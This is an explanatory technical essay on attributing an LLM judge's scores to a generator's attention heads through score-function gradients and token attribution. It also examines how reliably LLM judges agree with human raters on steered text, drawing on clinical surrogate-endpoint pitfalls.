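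Weighting tokens one at a time leaves a further error even without a cap. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, explain that a ratio for a single decision corrects for the choice made at that point, but not for how often the modified model would have reached it. For example, the tenth sentence of a villain's monologue depends on nine earlier ones that the ordinary model would rarely have written.

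### The score-function gradient

A third method estimates the gradient of $J$ without differentiating the judge. It is called the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. ("Score" here is a statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability and has nothing to do with the judge's score.) For a single prompt, the derivation takes two steps:

$$\nabla_z J = \sum_y S(x,y)\,\nabla_z p_z(y \mid x) = \sum_y p_z(y \mid x)\,S(x,y)\,\nabla_z \log p_z(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[S(x,y)\,\nabla_z \log p_z(y \mid x)\right].$$

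The first step moves the gradient inside the sum, and the second uses $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The gradient of $\log p_z(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to push the activation to make that response more probable. The formula averages these directions, weighted by the judge's score for each response. The score is only a multiplier, so the judge can be a commercial model whose internals are hidden, or even a person, but the target model's internals must be accessible.

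Researchers normally subtract a baseline $b$ from the score. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_z \log p_z(y \mid x)] = 0$. Any $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled response therefore leaves the answer unchanged:

$$\nabla_z J = \mathbb{E}\left[(S(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_z \log p_z(y \mid x)\right].$$

The baseline reduces noise in the estimate. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to the question about opening a restaurant, a candid one that scores 1 and a flattering one that scores 0. It gives the candid answer 40% of the time, and $z$ adds directly to the log-odds of that answer. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.6 for the candid answer and −0.4 for the flattering one. Without a baseline, the average is $0.4 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, which is the true slope. With $b = 0.4$, the average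 is still 0.24, but the variance of an estimate from a single response falls by a factor of nine, from 0.086 to 0.0096.

A baseline can help much more with a reward model, whose scores may include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If that constant adds 5 to both scores, the variance rises to 7.5 without a baseline but stays at 0.0096 with a baseline of 5.4.

In practice, researchers don't know the average score in advance. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) gives a standard solution, which is to sample $k$ responses to the same prompt and, for each response, use the average score of the other $k-1$ as the baseline. Leaving out the response's own score keeps the baseline independent of that response.

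To estimate a component's effect, the researcher multiplies the gradient by the change in activation and adds up the result over the token positions $t$:

$$\Delta_c \approx \mathbb{E}\left[(S(x,y) - b)\sum_t (\tilde z_t - z_t)^\top \nabla_{z_t} \log p_z(y \mid x)\right].$$

The researcher samples responses from the unmodified model, has the judge grade them, feeds each one back through the model by teacher forcing, and runs one backward pass from its log-probability. That pass gives the gradient for every head and MLP layer at every position, so the researcher can use the same graded responses for the whole search. For ablation, $\tilde z_t$ is zero or an average activation. Patching from a different prompt requires counterparts to the activations at the response's tokens, which the researcher can create by feeding the model the same response after that prompt.

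With the earlier figures of $\sigma = 0.1$ and 600 tokens, the sum over positions has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$, and the score minus its baseline has a standard deviation of about 0.49. If the two are roughly independent, the estimate from a single response has a standard deviation of about 1.2, or 120 percentage points, so detecting a 2-point effect takes about 28,000 responses. That is three times as many as resampling needs for one condition, but the same 28,000 responses cover all 368 heads, which would take 3.5 million responses with resampling.

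The noise comes mostly from length, because one score covers 600 tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single final reward for a long text makes it hard to tell which tokens were responsible for it. Every token in a well-rated response gets the same credit, so we have to average over many responses to find the ones that mattered.

The saving also depends on the expected score being nearly linear between $z$ and $\tilde z$. In the two-answer example, the gradient predicts that raising $z$ by 1 will increase the share of candid answers by 24 points, and the true increase is 24.4. For an increase of 3 in $z$, it predicts 72 points, which would bring the share to 112%, but the true increase is 53 points, to 93%. An intervention that changes token probabilities by 10% throughout a long response is not small, so the figure of 28,000 is optimistic about how well the gradient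 predicts the final effect, even if it is right about the noise.

Evidence from tasks with a correct answer suggests that gradients work better for some components than for others. Arora and colleagues found, on a benchmark of such tasks, that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with the stronger methods about MLP layers but not about attention heads. Direct intervention is also imperfect. For the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, changing one component at a time ranked head 9.6, a name mover, among the least important, as did two of the gradient methods. This may be because other heads compensate.

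A sensible compromise is to shortlist components by gradient and then resample responses only for those. Screening 368 heads with 28,000 responses, then retesting the top ten with 9,400 new responses for each head and for a new baseline, would take about 131,000 responses in total, or 4% of the full scan. This would still miss a head whose gradient is close to zero at its normal activation but whose removal changes the score. Measuring the probability of a few prewritten responses would take less compute, but those probabilities are a different objective from the expected score.

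### How close published work has come

Few studies appear to use this estimator to rank a text-generating model's heads or latents by their effect on a judge's score, although several use parts of the method.

Poupart and colleagues average the score-function gradient with respect to an activation and add the result to the activation as a steering vector. They tested this on networks that navigate a grid or play chess or football, so the rewards came from game outcomes and moves, and the actions were not words. Their grid experiment shows a weakness in the more common method of subtracting average activations. The network could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route, and it took the upper one 43% of the time. At the fork, its activation was the same whichever way it then went, so subtracting the averages there gave exactly zero. The activations differed only later, when they reflected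 where the network already was. The score-function gradient differs between the two actions even when the activations are identical. Steering with it made the network take the upper route 82% of the time, compared with 41% when steering with the difference of averages.

Likewise, a language model's activations just before the first word of its answer about the restaurant are the same whether sampling then produces "That's brilliant" or "That's risky". The difference between average activations over candid and flattering replies may therefore mostly reflect the effects of words already written.

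*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trains steering vectors for a language model using an objective similar to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of policy gradient that compares several responses to the same prompt. It then uses a separate method, path patching, to locate the components involved in the vectors' effects. Path patching is a version of activation patching that follows specific connections between components.

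*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses REINFORCE to select attention heads in the evaluator, turning a general model into a judge for a particular criterion with no more than 130 labelled examples. The researchers average each head's activation over examples of correct evaluations, then spend 600 REINFORCE steps learning which heads should receive those averages. Each head has its own probability of being included, so REINFORCE samples sets of heads rather than texts. To score a response, they insert the averages at the chosen heads, ask the model whether the response meets the criterion, and take the probability of "Yes" as the reward. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgements, from 71.97% for plain prompting to 77.24%. The method selects heads that help a model judge according to human labels, so it does not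 show which heads in another model produced the text being judged.

The same method could be applied to a generator by drawing random sets of its heads, intervening on each set, and having a judge grade the resulting text. Each grade would then provide information about many heads. But intervening on many heads together could easily damage the text, and the scores would then mostly reflect that damage.

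Arora and colleagues come closest, with a method that uses a judge's score to rank the rows of a generator's weight matrices. They take a model before and after fine-tuning and give each row a learned importance. At each training step, they choose a random row count and blend the two versions, taking roughly that many of the most important rows from one and the rest from the other. The blended model writes several responses to each prompt, and a small fine-tuned judge rates each response from 1 to 5. They then use the ratings to update every row's importance with a policy gradient. Because the row count varies between steps, the method produces a ranking from which a researcher can take as many rows as needed.

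In their test, switching the top 1% or 2% of the weights was enough to change the judged behaviour with little loss of general ability. Choosing weights by gradient times change in weight, using the same judge's scores, reduced general ability much more. This comparison favours learning the ranking over computing it from a linear approximation. Because the ranking is of weights, it shows which fine-tuning changes matter, not which activations drive a particular reply. Arora and colleagues also divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation and each response's log-probability by its length. This is common in training, but the gradient is then no longer exactly that of the expected score.

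### Tracing the score back to the words

When the scorer is a reward model or an open-weight judge, researchers can differentiate the score itself. The gradient runs backwards through the scorer to the embeddings of the words it read. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, do this with a judge that answers "True" or "False" to the question of whether a response meets a criterion. If $e_t$ is the embedding of the response's $t$-th token and $q(d \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the judge gives to its verdict $d$, the token's contribution is

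$$a_t = e_t^\top\, \nabla_{e_t} \log q(d \mid x, y).$$

The contributions $a_t$ come from a linear approximation. They add up to roughly the change in the verdict's log-probability that would result from setting every embedding of the response to zero. One backward pass gives the contributions of all the tokens. The comparison point is artificial, though, because judges are not trained on zero embeddings.

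Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a more concrete question, which is how much the reward would fall if a padding token took a given token's place. Measuring this directly takes one run of the reward model for every token in the response. They approximate it with

$$I_t \approx (e_t - e_\varnothing)^\top\, \nabla_{e_t} R,$$

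where $R$ is the reward and $e_\varnothing$ the embedding of the padding token. This needs one forward and one backward pass, however long the response is.

Both methods improved training. Zhang and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.9 on a set of research questions, compared with 65.9 when every token received the same credit. But better training doesn't prove that the contributions are accurate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximated values can be noisy, so they keep the original reward as the main signal. They also use only the size of each contribution. A version that included the sign, which shows whether a token raised or lowered the reward, performed worse. They suggest this may be because the positive and negative terms don't balance. The sign is essential for interpretability, because a word that makes a reply sound candid may have as much influence as one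 that makes it sound flattering.

*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, found that in two production reward models, linear attribution of the score to internal components did not predict which components mattered when researchers intervened on them. Attributing the score to words in the response relies on a similar linear assumption, so it also calls for caution. Researchers can test this assumption with little compute by deleting or replacing the few words with the largest contributions and scoring the text again.

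Even an accurate attribution only explains what the scorer responded to. Suppose a reply about the restaurant gets a low score for candour, and the gradient points to the word "brilliant". The target model may have written it because one head copied the user's enthusiasm, or because a latent made the whole reply gushing. The gradient can't distinguish these explanations because it stops at the embedding of "brilliant". It can't pass through the random draw that chose the word, so it never reaches the target model. Researchers could let the gradient through by replacing the drawn word with a blend of embeddings, but then both models would be processing something other than text.

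Using the same model as writer and judge doesn't solve this either. Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the target model, from before training, as the judge, but gradients inside that copy describe how it processes a finished reply, not how the target model generated it.

To reach the generator, Zhang and colleagues convert the contributions into a reward $r_t$ for each token and train with GRPO, which brings back the score-function gradient. An interpretability study could likewise replace the single score with separate credits:

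$$\nabla_z J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_t\, \nabla_z \log p_z(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k.$$

Each token is credited only with its own reward and those of later tokens. This should reduce noise, but it omits any effect a token has on the rewards of earlier ones. Such effects can occur because the judge reads the whole reply before giving its verdict. For example, if the reply ends with "but keep your job for now", that ending may change how much "brilliant" contributes. The resulting bias could shift credit between components that act early in a reply and those that act late. Researchers can check for it by also ranking the components with the undivided score, which requires no new text, and then resampling those on which the two rankings disagree.

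## How well judges agree with people on the text that altered models write

All the methods for estimating a component's effect take the judge's scores as given, so their results are only as good as those scores. Steering can make a model's text repetitive, theatrical or off-topic in ways that ordinary responses rarely are, which makes it awkward to judge. Agreement between judges and people on such text ranges from good to mediocre, depending on what the judge rates and which people it is compared with.

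### Two human checks on steered text

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, included a small human check of its judge. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that five people each rated 30 texts from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, steered with six methods. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which gives separate marks from 0 to 2 for expressing the target concept, staying relevant to the instruction and reading fluently. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, and people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57.

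So the judge did about as well as one more person, but a single person is not very accurate here. If each rater's score is a shared consensus plus an independent personal error, a correlation of 0.57 between raters means that one rater has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.57} \approx 0.75$ with the consensus. The judge's correlation with the consensus would be $0.58/\sqrt{0.57} \approx 0.77$, and that of the average of five raters about 0.93. The judge could therefore replace one member of a panel but not the whole panel, and about 41% of the variation in its scores would be unrelated to the consensus.

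The sample was also small. If all five people read the same 30 texts, the 95% interval for one rater's correlation of 0.58 with the judge runs from about 0.28 to 0.78, and pooling the raters narrows it only somewhat. About five texts per method are too few to show whether the judge treats the methods equally.

Yang and colleagues cite this check to justify using the same judge to compare 23 methods on two models, although they also use benchmarks that need no judge. Some of the differences they report are tiny. On 1,000 English prompts, a form of fine-tuning called LoRA raised the concept score by 1.078, and a steering method called FLAS raised it by 1.061. That gap equals a one-mark change in 17 of 1,000 responses.

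They also tested prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With DiffMean, which steers along the difference between average activations, fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the other languages. Steering may damage text more in those languages, or the judge may penalise errors in them more heavily. The AxBench check is too narrow to separate the two explanations.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger check in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, using 1,200 continuations drawn at random from all their combinations of model, concept and method. The methods included prompting and fine-tuning as well as steering. They divided the texts among themselves and rated them without knowing where each came from, following the same instructions as their judge, the open model OLMo2-32B. They also rated 200 texts for a separate task, removing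 toxicity.

They measured agreement with linear kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes a gap of two marks twice as much as a gap of one. The percentages below are shares of the texts in each row.

| Criterion | Same mark | One mark apart | Two marks apart | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target concept present | 992 (84%) | 141 (12%) | 55 (5%) | 0.779 |
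| Fluency | 1,004 (85%) | 169 (14%) | 15 (1%) | 0.620 |
| Follows the instruction | 817 (69%) | 326 (27%) | 45 (4%) | 0.456 |
| Toxicity removed | 172 (86%) | 28 (14%) | 0 | 0.856 |

The judge and the raters gave the same mark slightly more often for fluency than for the concept, but kappa is lower for fluency because those marks varied less and would often match by chance. The table's figures imply that randomly paired marks would differ by an average of 0.96 for the concept and 0.44 for fluency.

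In more than half of the one-mark gaps on instruction following (176 texts), people gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Many of these texts elaborated on the prompt without really carrying it out. For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief".

Macocco and colleagues say that agreement is close to that for the other criteria once this mismatch is taken into account. That is a reasonable way to explain the low kappa, but the errors all go in one direction. These cases alone raise the judge's average by about 0.15 marks relative to people's. A component that makes definitions more common would therefore raise the judge's score for instruction following more than people's ratings would justify.

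Combining scores can also magnify small disagreements. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three marks and sets it to zero if any of them is zero. If the other two marks are both 2, a disagreement over whether fluency deserves 1 or 0 changes the overall score from 1.5 to 0, which is three-quarters of its range.

On the 30 texts that all of Macocco and colleagues' raters scored, the raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.82 across all pairs of raters and all criteria. The judge's agreement with the raters comes close to this on the concept but falls well short on fluency and instruction following. AxBench's judge compared better with people partly because AxBench's human raters agreed less with each other. Researchers who designed a study probably share an understanding of its criteria that outside participants lack, so a judge can more easily match the level of agreement among outsiders.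 A paper that claims "human-level agreement" should therefore also report how well the human raters agreed with each other.

### Close averages, conflicting verdicts

Two judges can agree closely about a method and still disagree about many of the texts behind the result. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered Llama 3.2 3B's answers to climate questions towards one of four values, such as accuracy or social justice. Their judge, DeepSeek-Chat, compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and chose the answer that put more emphasis on a given value. They define the net steering effect as

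$$\text{net effect} = P(\text{steered wins on the target value}) - P(\text{steered wins on the other values}),$$

where the second term is an average over the three other values. It shows whether steering towards social justice does anything beyond making the model more opinionated in general. Correcting for the overlap between the four steering directions raised the net effect from 5.9% to 14.0%.

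Pan and colleagues then had GPT-4o repeat the judging. The two judges' figures for the corrected method were close, at 15.25% and 15.42%, but their kappa on individual comparisons was only 0.393. With two equally common verdicts, that kappa would mean the judges agreed about 70% of the time. If ties were an equally common third verdict, they would have agreed about 60% of the time.

Random errors can explain this pattern. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, both answers are equally common, and each judge finds the right one with probability $a$, making its errors independently. Then

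$$\kappa = (2a-1)^2, \qquad \text{measured win rate} = \tfrac12 + (2a-1)\left(\text{true win rate} - \tfrac12\right).$$

A kappa of 0.393 gives $a \approx 0.81$ and $2a - 1 \approx 0.63$. An intervention that truly wins 60% of comparisons would then appear to win about 56%. Detecting it would take about 2.5 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. But the effects of all components would shrink by the same factor, so a large enough sample would still rank them correctly.

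Pan and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on averages over hundreds of comparisons. This is a sound way to handle random error, although luck probably helped make the two figures so close. Even with all 200 questions from the main experiment, this much random disagreement would typically put the two judges' averages a point or two apart. The judges may also share some errors, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that people would agree with them.

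Claims about single components rely on much less averaging. The 14.0% combines results for four values, whose net effects were 23.2% for social justice, 16.3% for accuracy, 13.4% for technology and economics, and 2.7% for the interests of future generations. Each effect was measured on 200 questions, so its standard error is about 4 points. The correction clearly works for social justice, but its effect for future generations is indistinguishable from zero. On a larger model with 100 questions, three corrected methods had net effects of 6.0%, 4.2% and 3.4%, and Pan and colleagues warn that these differences are within the noise. A ranking of several hundred attention heads depends on many differences of this size.

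When a claim is about a single reply, averaging can't reduce the judge's errors. If a researcher wants to know which head made one answer about the restaurant flattering, the judge has to be right that the answer is flattering. A second judge would reject 30% to 40% of the verdicts in Pan and colleagues' study.

They chose comparisons because scoring each answer separately worked even less well. On the same data, separate scores captured almost none of the shift in emphasis ($R^2$ below 0.03). The persona-feature searches used separate scores, which may be adequate for detecting exaggerated villainy but too coarse for detecting a slight change in emphasis.

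### Why clear-cut cases prove little

Testing a judge on easy examples can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a persona study asks people which of two responses is more evil, but uses only pairs in which the judge scored one response below 20 and the other above 70. People will nearly always agree with the judge when its scores are more than 50 points apart, but the differences that decide a component's rank are often only a few points.

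Suppose a person's score for each text equals the judge's score plus an independent, normally distributed difference with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. If the judge scores two texts $g$ points apart, the person ranks them in the same order with probability $\Phi\left(g/(s\sqrt{2})\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Gap between the judge's two scores | Same order, good judge ($s = 10$) | Same order, poor judge ($s = 20$) |
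|---|---|---|
| 50 points | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 20 points | 92% | 76% |
| 10 points | 76% | 64% |
| 5 points | 64% | 57% |
| 2 points | 56% | 53% |

In a test with 100 pairs that are 50 points apart, the good judge would get about 100 right and the poor one about 96. Both results would look excellent, but the poor judge does only slightly better than chance on pairs 5 points apart. *Artificial Hivemind* found that, in practice too, judges tracked human ratings less well when responses were of similar quality.

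Random errors on single pairs matter little in a search for components, because the search compares averages over hundreds of responses. But averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, such as mistaking theatrical language for malice, and these are hard to detect with easy pairs. A judge that scored every theatrical response 15 points too high for evil would still put nearly all of these pairs in the right order.

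Testing a judge only on coherent text leaves a similar gap. Many persona studies discard incoherent responses. If researchers then have people rate only the remaining responses, they learn nothing about how the judge handles text near the coherence limit, where the strongest steering settings often lie. They also can't find coherent responses that the judge wrongly discarded.

The filter can matter a great deal. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for when in training a model first has usable directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. At 17 stages in the training of OLMo-3 7B, they prompted the model to write texts expressing or suppressing each trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored each text from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They kept only texts that passed a threshold on both scores, then took the difference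 between the average activations for the two sets.

They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of training. The judge rated text from earlier stages as either incoherent or not expressing the trait, so they treat the date as conservative. They report high agreement between the judge and people, and checked their results with a second judge. For the dating, though, agreement matters most on the broken sentences of a barely trained model, because a more lenient coherence judge might have accepted text from an earlier stage.

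A better sample would draw at random from the settings the researcher wants to compare, including the unmodified model and the strongest interventions that pass the filter. Macocco and colleagues' sample comes closer because it covers all their methods. But it mixes texts that differ greatly in quality, so the overall kappa could be high even if agreement within a single method is low.

### Damaged text

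Steered text is also hard to validate because standard tests can miss the damage steering does. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). GPT-4.1-mini rated 200 responses per trait for persona and coherence, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

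As they increased the strength, coherence collapsed, sooner and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question requires only a letter, while small errors can build up over the hundreds of tokens in an open-ended reply.

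Other automatic measures did little better. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, declined modestly and only after coherence had begun to collapse. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, rose by similar amounts in both steering directions for Qwen, although coherence suffered more in one of them. Macocco and colleagues explain that endless repetition can score well on perplexity because it is easy to predict, while fluent writing in an unusual style can score badly. In their study, the share of distinct words in a text tracked judged fluency more closely than perplexity did.

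If a judge detects damage that MMLU misses, that is a reason to use it, but it also means there is no good automatic way to check it. Izawa and colleagues' main claim is that steering just three attention heads can produce a persona with less damage than steering the residual stream. They measured damage by a judge's coherence score, and they report that the judge's ratings are consistent with human evaluations.

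Their definition of coherence includes clarity, a lack of confusion and an absence of hallucinations. Successful steering towards the hallucination persona therefore lowers the coherence score by definition, even if every sentence is grammatical. Human raters who follow the same definition would lower their scores too, so a human check can't fix this.

AxBench's instructions avoid this kind of overlap by requiring the judge to ignore grammar and logic when it looks for the concept, and to ignore relevance when it rates fluency. But a meaningless string of words about the sea can then receive full marks for expressing "the sea". The concept score is therefore useful only alongside the fluency score, and Macocco and colleagues found weaker agreement between judges and people on fluency.

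A fluency judge can also give almost every output the top mark. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) compared its steering method with the best existing method on several benchmarks. On PersonalityBench, which tests how well a model expresses personality traits, both methods received average fluency marks between 4.99 and 5.00 for all six target models. On AxBench, the *MetaSteer* method scored between 1.27 and 1.67 out of 2. The tasks differ, so steering may have done less damage on PersonalityBench. But when almost all the marks are perfect, readers can't tell from them which of two interventions did more damage.

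For some targets, researchers can test a judge on damaged text without asking people. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to grade steered responses from 0 to 4 for concepts at three levels of detail. At the most specific level, the target is often a literal string, such as "hooray" as a sign of enthusiasm. A text search can supply reference labels for thousands of these responses, however garbled. Comparing the judge's grades with those labels would show whether it misses the string or gives credit for it when it is absent, but not whether it recognises enthusiasm expressed in other words.

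### Biases that an agreement figure can hide

Length is the easiest bias to measure. Pan and colleagues found correlations below 0.28 between a response's length and any of its scores, and concluded that length was not a confound. But their steering effects were small too. Their best method averaged a 56.8% win rate on the target value, which is what one would expect if steering raised emphasis by about 0.24 standard deviations. At the upper limit of 0.28, a response one standard deviation longer would score 0.28 standard deviations higher. Longer answers may really contain more emphasis, but a substantial change in length could account for an effect of this size. Comparing the lengths of steered and unsteered answers would show whether length changed that much.

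A judge comparing two responses may favour the one it reads first. Pan and colleagues randomise the order and take the majority of three verdicts. Randomising stops the bias from favouring either condition, but the bias still pulls the measured win rate towards 50%. If a judge picks the first response regardless of content in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 58%.

A judge's preference for a certain style is harder to remove. On the 176 texts in Macocco and colleagues' study, the judge rated answers too favourably when they elaborated on the prompt. Judges may also reward confident wording, tidy formatting or a polite tone when the rubric covers something else. Randomising the order doesn't help, because steering can change all of these features at once.

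Judges can also favour replies that agree with the user. This is a particular problem in studies of sycophancy, where the judge is supposed to detect that same behaviour. In the restaurant example, a judge might give a flattering reply a high mark for candour because it supports the user's plan. A researcher can test for this by keeping the reply fixed and changing the user's stated opinion. If the reply contains only facts about restaurants, its accuracy score should stay the same.

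Finally, a judge may prefer text that resembles its own. Comparing two versions of the same target model removes part of this bias, since both responses start from the same style, but some remains if steering moves the text closer to the judge's style or further from it. Macocco and colleagues reduced the risk by using a judge from a different developer than their target models.

Any of these biases may barely lower a judge's overall correlation with people. If only one response in ten has the feature that the judge overrates, the judge can still agree with people on the other nine. But an intervention that makes the feature common will appear to have a large effect that is spurious.

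### When people disagree with each other

All these checks treat people's ratings as the standard, but those ratings have biases of their own. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 participants work with one of six language models after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Before using the model, those who read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read an unflattering one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of participants' work, as graded by GPT-5, depended on the model's real capability, not on the description.

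Human raters who know which responses come from a steered model could also be influenced by their expectations. Blind rating, which Macocco and colleagues used in their check, guards against this. It also helps to ask raters about a specific text and criterion, because Morabito and colleagues found that changes in people's general impression of a model did not follow how well those people had done on the tasks.

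The tasks included some with no correct answer, such as writing an outreach message and inventing humorous acronyms. GPT-5 graded each submission on four dimensions, and the researchers averaged three grading runs. Averaging reduces random variation in GPT-5's scores but doesn't remove any systematic difference between its scores and people's. In a human check, GPT-5's scores correlated with people's about as strongly as people's scores correlated with each other.

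A judge that is "as good as a person" may track people's consensus closely or only weakly, depending on how well people agree with each other. If people's ratings have a correlation of 0.57 with each other, a judge that agrees with individual people equally well has a correlation of about 0.75 with their consensus. If people's ratings have a correlation of only 0.2, as could easily happen with jokes, such a judge has a correlation of 0.45 with the consensus, and 80% of the variation in its scores comes from something other than that consensus.

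Human raters may have no consensus for a judge to approximate. Some people think a candid adviser should open with encouragement, and others regard that as evasive. Averaging their ratings gives a middling score that neither group would accept. Adding more raters won't remove this disagreement, because it isn't noise. The researcher has to decide whose standard to use or report the groups separately.

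A single rater may find more than one mark acceptable for the same reply. Suppose everyone agrees that a reply deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 5 for candour. If raters must pick one and choose at random, two of them will agree only half the time. A judge that gives either mark will also match a rater half the time, so its low agreement isn't evidence of a mistake. Researchers can measure agreement more fairly by asking raters to select every mark they consider defensible and counting the judge as wrong only when its mark is outside that set.

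This more generous rule can hide a bias in the judge that matters in a search for components. For example, a judge scoring candour might give 4 to warmly worded replies and 3 to blunt ones, while people consider both marks defensible for both kinds. The rule would count every one of the judge's marks as correct. But if steering with a latent turned blunt replies into warm ones, the judge's score would rise by a full mark while people's average score stayed the same.

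To catch this, researchers need to check whether the judge and people agree on the effect of steering, as well as on individual scores. They could have people rate random samples from both the unmodified and the steered model, then compare the difference between the two averages with the judge's. This takes many ratings. If the judge and people disagree on whether a response is misaligned in 15% of cases, with errors in both directions, 30 responses per condition would give the comparison a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 460 responses per condition, or roughly 5,000 human ratings for ten shortlisted latents and a shared baseline.

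## When a change in the score stands for a change in the behaviour

A judge can be wrong about every text it reads and still measure the effect of an ablation correctly, as long as its average error is the same before and after. To see why, write the judge's score as $S = Y + e$, where $Y$ is the reference label (say, the average rating from a panel of people) and $e$ is the judge's error. If $\bar S_0$ is the average score of the unmodified model's responses and $\bar S_c$ the average after an intervention on component $c$, then

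$$\underbrace{\bar S_c - \bar S_0}_{\text{change in score}} = \underbrace{\bar Y_c - \bar Y_0}_{\text{change in behaviour}} + \underbrace{\bar e_c - \bar e_0}_{\text{change in error}}.$$

A judge that marks every response 10 points too high raises the average score by 10 points both with and without the intervention, so the difference stays the same. Random errors average out over enough responses, and errors that shrink every effect by the same factor don't change the ranking of components. Errors become a problem when some interventions change them more than others.

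### Two heads and a bias towards length

Suppose a judge's score equals a response's true quality plus 0.04 points for every word, and a researcher ablates two attention heads, one at a time. Without head A, the answers become 100 words shorter but no worse, so the score falls by 4 points. Without head B, they lose 3 points of quality but become 50 words longer, so the score falls by only 1 point.

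| Ablated head | Change in quality | Change in length | Change in error | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 words | −4 | −4 |
| B | −3 | +50 words | +2 | −1 |

Ranking by score puts head A first, although head B has the larger effect on quality. The researcher would credit head A with a contribution it doesn't make, and might drop head B from the shortlist. If removing a third head lowered quality by 1 point and added 50 words, its measured effect would even have the wrong sign, because the score would rise by 1.

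The usual check on a judge would probably miss this bias. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 10 points across responses, and length varies independently with a standard deviation of 100 words, which moves the score by 4 points. The correlation between score and quality is then $10/\sqrt{10^2 + 4^2} \approx 0.93$, far above the 0.58 between AxBench's judge and its human raters. The correlation is high because single responses differ widely in quality. But a comparison between heads depends on shifts of a few points in the average score, and the bias is as large as those shifts.

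### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have made this mistake with fatal results. Clinical trials often replace the outcome that matters, such as death, with a surrogate that doctors can measure sooner or more cheaply. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death, so drugs that suppress those beats looked promising. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to either that drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 who took the placebo.

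Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. They show that this can happen even when a surrogate meets several of the criteria statisticians had proposed. Unlike a heartbeat, a judge's score has no effect on the outcome, since the score and the label are two measurements of the same text. But the sign can still flip, as it did for the third head.

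Better agreement within each condition doesn't rule this out. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) describes a trial where the surrogate and the true outcome correlate perfectly within each group, but along a different line in each. Suppose the true outcome equals the surrogate in the control group and twice the surrogate in the treated group. If treatment lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 8, the average true outcome rises from 10 to 16. Cholesterol is a real surrogate for heart disease that works for one treatment and fails for another. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart disease, whereas hormone replacement therapy with combined oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol but raises the rate of heart disease, presumably by another route such as blood clotting.

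The same reversal can happen with yes-or-no outcomes when the surrogate counts serious and minor cases together. In a trial of finasteride, fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer, but more developed the high-grade form. Suppose a judge flags 40% of a model's replies as malicious, but only a quarter of those are malicious and the rest are theatrical. After an ablation, the judge flags only 30%, but half of those are malicious. If the judge misses no malicious replies, the malicious share of all replies has risen from 10% to 15%, even though the flagged share has fallen.

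### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is a response variable for which a test of "these treatments make no difference" is also a valid test of the same hypothesis for the true outcome. To make this checkable, he requires that once we know a patient's surrogate history, the treatment tells us nothing more about the patient's risk. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome. For a judged response, where time plays no part, the main condition becomes

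$$P(Y \mid S, c) = P(Y \mid S) \quad \text{for every intervention } c.$$

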